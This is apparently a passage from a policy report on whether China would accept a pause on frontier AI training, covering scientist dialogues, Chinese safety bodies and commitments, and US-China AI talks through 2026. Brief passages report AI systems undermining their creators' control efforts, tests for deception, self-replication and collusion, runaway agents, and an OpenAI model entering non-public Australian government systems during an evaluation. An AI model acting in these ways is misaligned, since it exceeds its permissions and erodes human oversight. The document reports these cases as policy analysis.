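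Statements from later dialogues were more urgent but dealt less with training. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants warned that some systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts." Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that they asked for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines on how systems behave, and research into designs that are safe from the start. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, signed the Shanghai statement, as did Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun.

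The 2026 meeting, in London, focused on misuse. The signatories, who again included Yao and Zhang, expected people with minimal technical skill to have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and prepare for biological misuse. Loss of control came up as one of the broader challenges ahead.

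This change of emphasis may reflect how quickly AI's hacking ability grew in 2026. It also fits what governments seem willing to discuss. After the World AI Conference that July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judged that proposals built around loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction" and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. If that is right, the dialogues may be moving away from a training pause and toward an agreement that Beijing could sign. A government that mainly worries about hackers has good reason to guard its models closely but much less reason to stop building better ones.

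Some unofficial dialogues cover subjects other than catastrophe. Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Another series, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and industry representatives discussed semiconductors and other subjects there, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Such meetings could be useful for working out a deal that exchanges access to chips for limits on AI, since the scientists at IDAIS have no particular expertise in export controls.

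### The Hong Kong forum

In September 2026, few Chinese critics had objected to slowing down itself. Gao Wen did on December 2, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, two days after Amodei and Altman renewed their appeals. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Both Faisal and Kanchwala (2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*) relay a South China Morning Post report, so they are not independent sources.

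As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. This overlaps with the first Beijing red line, because a system that improves itself without permission has presumably exceeded its design. But a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen, or hacks a bank to steal money, may be working as designed. Gao's exception, as reported, would not cover these two abilities, which the Beijing signatories would forbid.

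Xue, who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a serious difficulty for Gao because, if Xue is right, regulators could not identify the dangerous systems beforehand and restrict only those. They would have to test models during training and stop a run when the warning signs appeared, much as the Venice signatories had proposed. Gao would let development continue unless someone showed a specific danger, whereas the dialogue statements that Yao and Xue have signed put the burden of proof on the developer. Since nobody can yet prove much either way, the side with that burden will usually lose.

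Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting a few powerful people with vested interests set the pace of AI, and thought evidence and market forces should set it instead. An agreement between governments would address his objection to company chiefs but not his preference for the market, because competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Gong offered civil aviation as a model of strict safety rules coexisting with innovation. The comparison supports limits more than he may have intended, because a new aircraft design can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators sometimes ground a whole fleet after a crash.

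The panelists were more open to cooperation than the headlines suggest. They agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and they saw room for Beijing and Washington to work together through the new official channels for discussing AI risks and reporting incidents. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones each must report. But Gao expected cooperation to speed up AI progress, while supporters of a pause want it to halt frontier training.

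Gao's speech deserves more weight as evidence about a pause than the telecoms commentators' remarks in the Global Times, because he has a formal advisory role and objected to the slowdown itself. But he was answering two American executives, and neither Faisal nor Kanchwala quotes him on what China should do if the United States accepted the same limits. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), a report on the forum by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on the value of cooperation and did not mention the slowdown that Gao opposed.

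### An AI safety institute without inspectors

The scientists' main achievement inside China is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit. After Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese equivalent. CnAISDA is a network that includes most of the likely candidates, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its website lists an address at Tsinghua, which is a member along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

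CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, according to Singer and colleagues. Some of its members test models, but the association showed no sign of taking on that work itself. MIRI calls it "China's own AI safety institute," which overstates its role, since the British and American institutes test frontier models. Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA largely because Beijing wants a place in global talks. They were puzzled that one member is a center for industrial development whose duties include coordinating the national semiconductor association, and suggest the center may be there to balance the people who worry about safety.

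CnAISDA gained some standing in July 2025, when it ran the first major session on safety at the World AI Conference. Huo Fupeng, an official from China's economic planning agency, said there that CnAISDA's founders had acted with government support. An American negotiator would therefore have somebody credible to talk to about dangerous capabilities. But an agreed training limit would need a body that could enter a Chinese company's data center and read its records, and CnAISDA has no known power to do either.

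### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance frontier safety research. CnAISDA released a revised version in July 2025, and five more companies had joined by then: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The first three make phones or telecoms equipment and the other two are cybersecurity companies, so their joining is weak evidence about whether frontier developers had become more cautious.

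The revision added requirements that signatories prevent risks "in frontier fields," assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, and take part in international dialogues on safety. But the drafters dropped the original references to AI agents and robots and did not define the frontier risks. None of the commitments Concordia AI describes would require a company to stop training at any capability level.

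It is also hard to tell whether the companies have kept their commitments. The organizers published summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and of little help in judging any one company. A foreign government would learn very little from them about how these companies would behave under a pause.

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and tested whether 18 leading models had reached its early-warning indicators or red lines. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. These are close to the risks on the Beijing list, with manipulation and collusion added. So at least one major Chinese laboratory can test for the dangers that a conditional pause would depend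 on, although it has no authority to act on what it finds in another company's model.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve in proportion to capability, which he calls the "45-degree law." Taken literally, this would require a developer whose safety work fell behind to let it catch up before advancing capability further. Huo praised the idea at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. He may have taken it to mean only that development and safety both matter, which the government often says.

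Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, has given up some capability for safety. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking. Few of the other promises involved a real sacrifice. Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese company will, on its own, remove one dangerous skill while keeping its general progress.

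Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and many other Chinese models. Removing material from the training data suits such models, because users can strip out a filter or a habit of refusing far more easily than they can teach a model a missing skill. But open release is incompatible with the Oxford plan to shut down every copy of a dangerous system. The Chinese government does not seem to object to open release. The Asia Society found in July 2026 that leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, although it thought the consensus for openness might not last.

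Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI, the technology that worries the scientists most. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes a race between the two countries to build it. Building it need not cross the Beijing red line if people approve each step, but companies in a race have an incentive to approve quickly.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on its chips. In a blog post that went viral in September 2026, he predicted that AI would probably match him at this within a year (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He wrote that he kept working because if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. Liu was mourning his craft, not predicting human extinction, but a coordinated pause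 is meant to solve the same problem, that nobody gains by stopping alone. An agreement that stopped every company would remove his reason for continuing. But he also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which could happen under a freeze that left Anthropic ahead.

### How much the advisers influence policy

The worried scientists have access to senior officials. When the dialogue participants met in Beijing in 2024, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm," according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organizers' account, and the officials may only have been polite. In July 2025 Yao joined a meeting with Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. In March 2026 Xue appeared on a panel about AI governance with a former vice minister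 of science at a forum hosted by the State Council's research center, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026).

There are also signs that the leadership has picked up their ideas. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control," and Xi used the same phrase in July 2026. The phrase alone is weak evidence, since Chinese AI policy has long stressed controllability, which can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication, found Xi's reference to "loss of control" more interesting because it was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But they thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about AI systems with the wrong goals, as safety researchers do.

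Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist and former university president, may have had a more direct influence. He briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later, in his first public comments on frontier safety, he warned in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." He added that rushing to deploy AI brings only a temporary advantage and weakens human oversight. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. China's September 2026 safety framework included recursive self-improvement among its risks, but officials could equally have got the idea from American companies' announcements.

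State media have also published some of these arguments. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times ran *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which reported that no winner of the AI race could escape its safety risks. The Chinese experts it quoted used this argument to criticize Washington and call for cooperation.

Most of the evidence against a strong influence is what the government has not done. In 2023, regulators made their final rules on generative AI less restrictive than the draft, as the party was trying to revive the economy after its Covid lockdowns. In March 2024, the scientists asked for immediate registration of large training runs, but there is still no sign of a Chinese rule requiring it. Singer and colleagues found that by mid-2025 CnAISDA had yet to turn its international work into substantive safety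 policy at home. Supporters of faster development also have good access, as Gao's seat on the advisory committee shows.

The scientists have probably influenced which dangers Chinese leaders talk about, but there is little evidence that they have influenced how fast Chinese companies are allowed to train models. Their influence would make an American offer easier to discuss, because Beijing could consult people who understand red lines, safety cases and verification, but it would not decide Beijing's answer. The next test of their influence is China's first comprehensive AI law, which Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was working on faster. The scientists will have made progress if the law requires companies to register large training runs, or lets a regulator hold one back until the developer has shown that it is safe, since the present rules do neither.

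## What China and the United States have agreed in AI talks

Neither government is known to have offered the other a training pause, apart from the unconfirmed report that Chinese diplomats floated one. Their officials and leaders have discussed AI several times since May 2024. They have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, to hold a regular dialogue, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements limits how large a model either country may train.

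### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator took part in supporting roles. McGuire complained that China had sent diplomats to a technical meeting. He was right that diplomats led the Chinese side, but it also included technical agencies.

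The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep communicating about AI risks. The Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI sector, including the chip controls, and wanted the United Nations at the center of global governance, an approach the Americans did not endorse. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and announced no joint project or rules.

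Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. If so, holding the meeting achieved most of what China wanted. Talks held for that purpose are also easy to suspend when relations sour. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it could do the same with the AI talks.

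That November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi made the only firm commitment of the Biden years. They agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House announcement reported by Geopolitechs. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed to keep AI from making that decision.

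The commitment was easy to make, since neither leader is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war. Neither government announced a way to verify it, and it appears to allow AI that advises the person who decides, for example by warning of incoming missiles. It is still some evidence, though weak, against the idea that Beijing will refuse any limit on AI until it gets chips, because US export controls on chips were in force when Xi agreed to it.

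### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration was lukewarm about resuming the safety talks, and for more than a year the two governments mostly argued about chips. They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

The White House had not formally announced any such dialogue by then. It had presented the visit as a commercial success in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that Washington promoted its deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," and Chinese officials have since described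 the AI dialogue as part of it.

Trump confirmed in a Fox News interview that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He said he wanted some, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other." Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models," and mentioned the recent jump in the power of Anthropic's Mythos model.

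Both governments have good reason to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and they could do so without slowing training. But Bessent's aim may be hard for China to accept, because many of the best Chinese models are free for anyone to download, including non-state actors. A strict protocol would require China to change how its companies release models, while the leading American companies already mostly keep theirs closed.

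### New York and Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began on September 20 in New York, during eight hours of trade talks at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American one. The talks also covered tariffs and supplies of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need and whose supply China dominates.

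According to *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场* (2026), a commentary from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), the Americans proposed both the dialogue and a system for reporting incidents, and made clear that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the dialogue's agenda. The commentary also noted that the Americans were much keener than the Chinese to publicize the results. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI one short sentence after several on trade.

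According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent told CNBC the next day that he hoped the two sides could work out protocols and reach a common understanding of the main risks. He listed those risks as runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. The American list therefore included loss of control, at least in the limited form of agents that escape their operators. Bessent did not mention the pace of development as a subject for the talks.

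Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and the Chinese State Council. Officials from the two countries later explained the deal differently, as Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported.

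| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Relation to global rules | The dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | China wants a global system with the United Nations at its center, and will also keep talking to Washington |

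The American name for the talks, the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because they are about AI in general. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial." In the debate over a pause, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building. Neither government has agreed to discuss whether anyone should build it.

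The difference in names could still cause disputes. An American official might later argue that the incident channel covers only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official, whose text uses the term "AI," might expect a warning about any system that does serious damage. The Chinese text also does not mention the White House's claim that Xi had accepted the new term, which suggests that one government's announcement is an unreliable guide to what both have agreed.

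The two governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stan reports that before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That gives some idea of the scale they had in mind, but the White House fact sheet does not include that criterion. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other.

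By mid-November, Bessent was describing a direct channel for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what the receiving government should do after an alert.

A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. An American AI system breaking into a foreign government's computers sounds like the kind of event the channel is for, but Washington could reasonably have decided that it did not need to tell Beijing, because the damage was small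 and the victim was neither China nor the United States. Washington also could not have told Beijing until it had learned of the breach itself, so a useful channel would need domestic rules that make companies report such events quickly.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered such an attack would also have a motive to call it an accident, so the two sides would probably have to exchange some technical evidence. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although distrust may hinder even those.

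An agreed definition would also be useful for a conditional pause, because the governments would need to decide which model behaviors are dangerous enough to stop training. A shared list of serious incidents would be a good start. Gong Ke asked for such a list at the Hong Kong forum in December, so he evidently did not think the two governments had one yet.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue had listed neither subject. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that even the American agenda contained no commitment to slow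 AI development.

On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Xi and Trump still held their summit three days later.

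Bessent is the only source for the most important result of that meeting. On November 20 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when militaries use AI, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's major achievements.

Bessent described the agreement in two very different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." Read literally, this would forbid a drone from choosing its own target or a ship's defenses from firing automatically at an incoming missile. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The second version would permit both weapons if a person had launched the operation, and it is closer to what either country's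 armed forces could accept.

The Chinese account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control." That could include military AI, but he had used the same general phrase in July. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account also says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence," but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

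Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI or repeat the Lima commitment on nuclear decisions. Perhaps Putin objected to including it, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The declaration set no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

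Trump and Xi probably said something like what Bessent reported. Bessent had traveled with Trump to Shenzhen, and China has asked for human control of weapons since at least 2023, when Zhang Jun told the Security Council that machines must not kill autonomously. But an oral understanding that only one side has described is much weaker than the Lima commitment, because neither government could cite a published text if the other's weapon later acted alone.

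### The November round and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date by November 17. On October 8 a reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she suggested asking the department in charge, according to 北京日报's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which led the Geneva talks, was no longer running the dialogue.

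China and the United States may count the Shenzhen summit as the November round, since it fits what Bessent described in September. He said then that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session on AI, any exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. If the presidents' conversation was the whole round, the officials who would have to settle the technical details may not have met since September.

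Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is trade, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce. Officials have not publicly named an AI item. Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability" relationship. The plan could include AI, since Guo has described the AI dialogue as part of building that relationship.

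### The American position on international limits

The White House objects to international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded to the September deal by rejecting any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

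These statements conflict with Chinese policy. China wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance, while Kratsios and Trump have rejected global rules no matter who writes them. The United States would therefore almost certainly reject a Chinese proposal for a pause under the United Nations, even a sincere one.

The administration rejects a pause between two countries because it wants to stay ahead, not because of Kratsios's principle, which doesn't rule one out. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In September he had said that AI companies were responsible for what their agents did and could slow down whenever they liked. That left the decision to each company, whereas most supporters of a pause want governments to act.

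American officials have been more willing to discuss limits on how people use AI than limits on training it. The Lima commitment, the military understanding that Bessent described and the plan to keep models from non-state actors all concern use, and none of them limits how large a model a government can train.

### What follows for the critics' claim

The talks have not tested Bessent's prediction that China would refuse a pause. Twelve days after making it, he spent eight hours with the Chinese vice premier who leads on AI talks, but no public account of the meeting suggests that he asked whether China would pause. He may have thought that asking would look weak, or he may not have wanted China to agree. The US government's refusal would be enough to prevent a pause, whatever China decided.

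The talks have given some evidence against the claim that China won't cooperate on AI risk at all. Beijing agreed to the nuclear commitment, the dialogue and the incident channel, and Xi kept asking for coordination after the November chip restrictions. Critics can fairly reply that China gave up nothing of value in any of these, though neither did the United States.

Some observers think the talks could eventually lead to limits. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary from its center on global AI governance, judged that the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. The sequence also resembles the slow route in the MIRI draft, where governments start with joint declarations and crisis channels and limit training much later. If officials exchange testing methods, they will get some practice at judging each other's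 models. They would need that practice under any agreement that allowed training to continue only after a model passed its tests.

Nuclear history offers some support for this hope, but also a reason for caution. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first agreement to limit strategic missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal grew enormously in between. If AI diplomacy took as long, the limits would come far too late for anyone who shares Amodei's worry about the next 6 to 12 months. Kratsios has also said that he does not want the dialogue to develop into governance, so American policy would have to change first.

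Others suspect that Beijing mainly wants chips. Its diplomats brought up the export controls in Geneva, and its commerce ministry places the new dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng can therefore discuss AI safety, tariffs and rare earths with the same Americans on the same day. That would make it easy to offer progress on safety in return for fewer controls. The Americans presumably expected this, since they deliberately kept the controls off the dialogue's agenda.

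The arrangement is weaker evidence of Chinese intentions because Washington also chose it. The Americans proposed the dialogue and chose Bessent, who already led their trade talks, to lead it. China then accepted the dialogue and the incident channel without any easing of chip restrictions, and Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after those restrictions became stricter. If Beijing had been using its participation to obtain chips, it would have had good reason to hold back at either point.

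China most likely talks about AI because talking commits it to little and helps stabilize its relationship with the United States. It is probably saving its demands on chips until it is asked for a concession, such as a limit on training. American negotiators could learn a good deal by asking He Lifeng what China would want in exchange for such a limit, even if they had no intention of meeting China's terms.

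## What China's leaders want from AI development

What Beijing would want in exchange for a limit on training depends partly on what it would lose. Most of the AI goals in China's official plans concern the use of AI in factories, homes and government offices, and a training pause would leave those goals largely intact. But Beijing also promises world leadership in AI in those plans, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

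### The official plans

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in July 2017, set goals for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It also set 2030 targets of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries. The plan calls AI a new focus of international competition and seeks a "first-mover advantage" in it. Written five years before ChatGPT, it cites China's voice and image recognition as strengths and does not define what would make a country the primary center. A pause that left the United States ahead in frontier models would make it harder for China to claim it had met the 2030 goal, though Beijing could still point to its robots and factories.

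The "AI Plus" program is mainly about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) told every province and ministry to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set a target of more than 70% adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which overstates the target. Smart terminals include phones, cars and home appliances, so much of the progress could come from people replacing old phones. Little of this adoption would need a more capable model than China already has.

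Lower-level officials have turned the program into quotas and investments. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up policy translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 benchmark companies. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car supply chains, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute. Other local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, The News International reports.

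China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in a DigiChina forum that the plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. Most of those mentions concern AI Plus, computing infrastructure, data and domestic technology. AGI appears once, at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and swarms. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) gives the English wording as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence," but the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI," a much more modest aim. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, points out that the government's work report for 2026 omits the term. She concludes that officials see AGI as worth pursuing but not urgent.

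| Stated goal | Where it appears | Effect of a halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| World-leading AI by 2030 | 2017 plan | Serious if the United States kept its lead in models, smaller if Beijing counted leadership in applications |
| Over 90% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2030 | AI Plus | Small, since companies could go on running existing models and adapting them within limits |
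| Exploring AGI and very large computing clusters | 15th Five-Year Plan | Research on AGI would mostly stop, and the largest clusters would lose one of their main uses |
| Self-reliance in chips and software | 15th Five-Year Plan | None directly, unless the agreement also restricted chip research, as the MIRI draft does |

### Whether the state is racing

American officials and executives often describe the United States and China as racing to AGI, or past it to superintelligence. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate over whether China's leaders also saw AI as such a race, and concluded that the skeptic had the stronger case. The Politburo had stressed the development of AGI in the spring of 2023. But a few months later the party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task, and said it was at an early stage.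 The industry ministry then listed AGI as a funding area alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would build data centers with 1,024 graphics chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

China's AI budgets also look small for a race. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but for the whole industry, including robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Alibaba committed about $52 billion over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

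Spending is an imperfect guide to China's intentions, because a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend its money on. ChinaTalk's skeptic reasonably answered that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several huge clusters, but scattered them among small and often underused data centers. A government determined to reach AGI would presumably have pooled them.

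ChinaTalk said that radical centralization of resources, together with a change of tone, could be a sign that China had joined the race. The new five-year plan moves slightly toward centralization by giving central planners more say over where data centers go and raising the possibility of ultra-large clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the planning is an attempt to get more out of scarce hardware. She is probably right, because local governments had built data centers to meet their own targets, often with little regard for demand.

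Government purchasing and subsidies favor Chinese hardware more than frontier research. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public tenders, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips, according to Charles Sun of Yale in the DigiChina forum. The AI company Zhipu needed to adapt its models to Huawei's chips to win large public contracts, and did so before the proposal was final. These incentives are consistent with a state that prioritizes independence over the next decade above having the best model next year.

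Chinese leaders and advisers are less consistent on competition. Vice Premier Ding warned against reckless competition at Davos in January 2025, but the following month Gao Wen, who later rejected a slowdown at the Hong Kong forum, wrote in People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition." The five-year plan refers to "fierce international competition" and contains repeated instructions for officials to accelerate. Chorzempa finds the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI plan, except that it gives the state a larger role.

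Most outside observers still doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a misleading narrative. Panelists in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* broadly agreed that Beijing treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy. China may emphasize adoption only because it is behind at the frontier, but an essay in American Affairs suggests that its leaders may sincerely believe AI's benefits will come from adoption. The reason matters for a pause, because if China is focusing on adoption only because it is behind, it might shift its focus to the frontier as soon as it had enough chips.

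Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue widespread adoption and frontier development at once. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the United States and China have different priorities but warns that the contrast hides other questions, such as how well either country can spread the technology. The evidence best supports a view close to Choyleva's, in which China pursues both but the government gives priority to adoption. Beijing has no crash program for superintelligence, but it is funding the industry that might build it and has shown no wish to restrain that industry.

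### What the company heads say they are building

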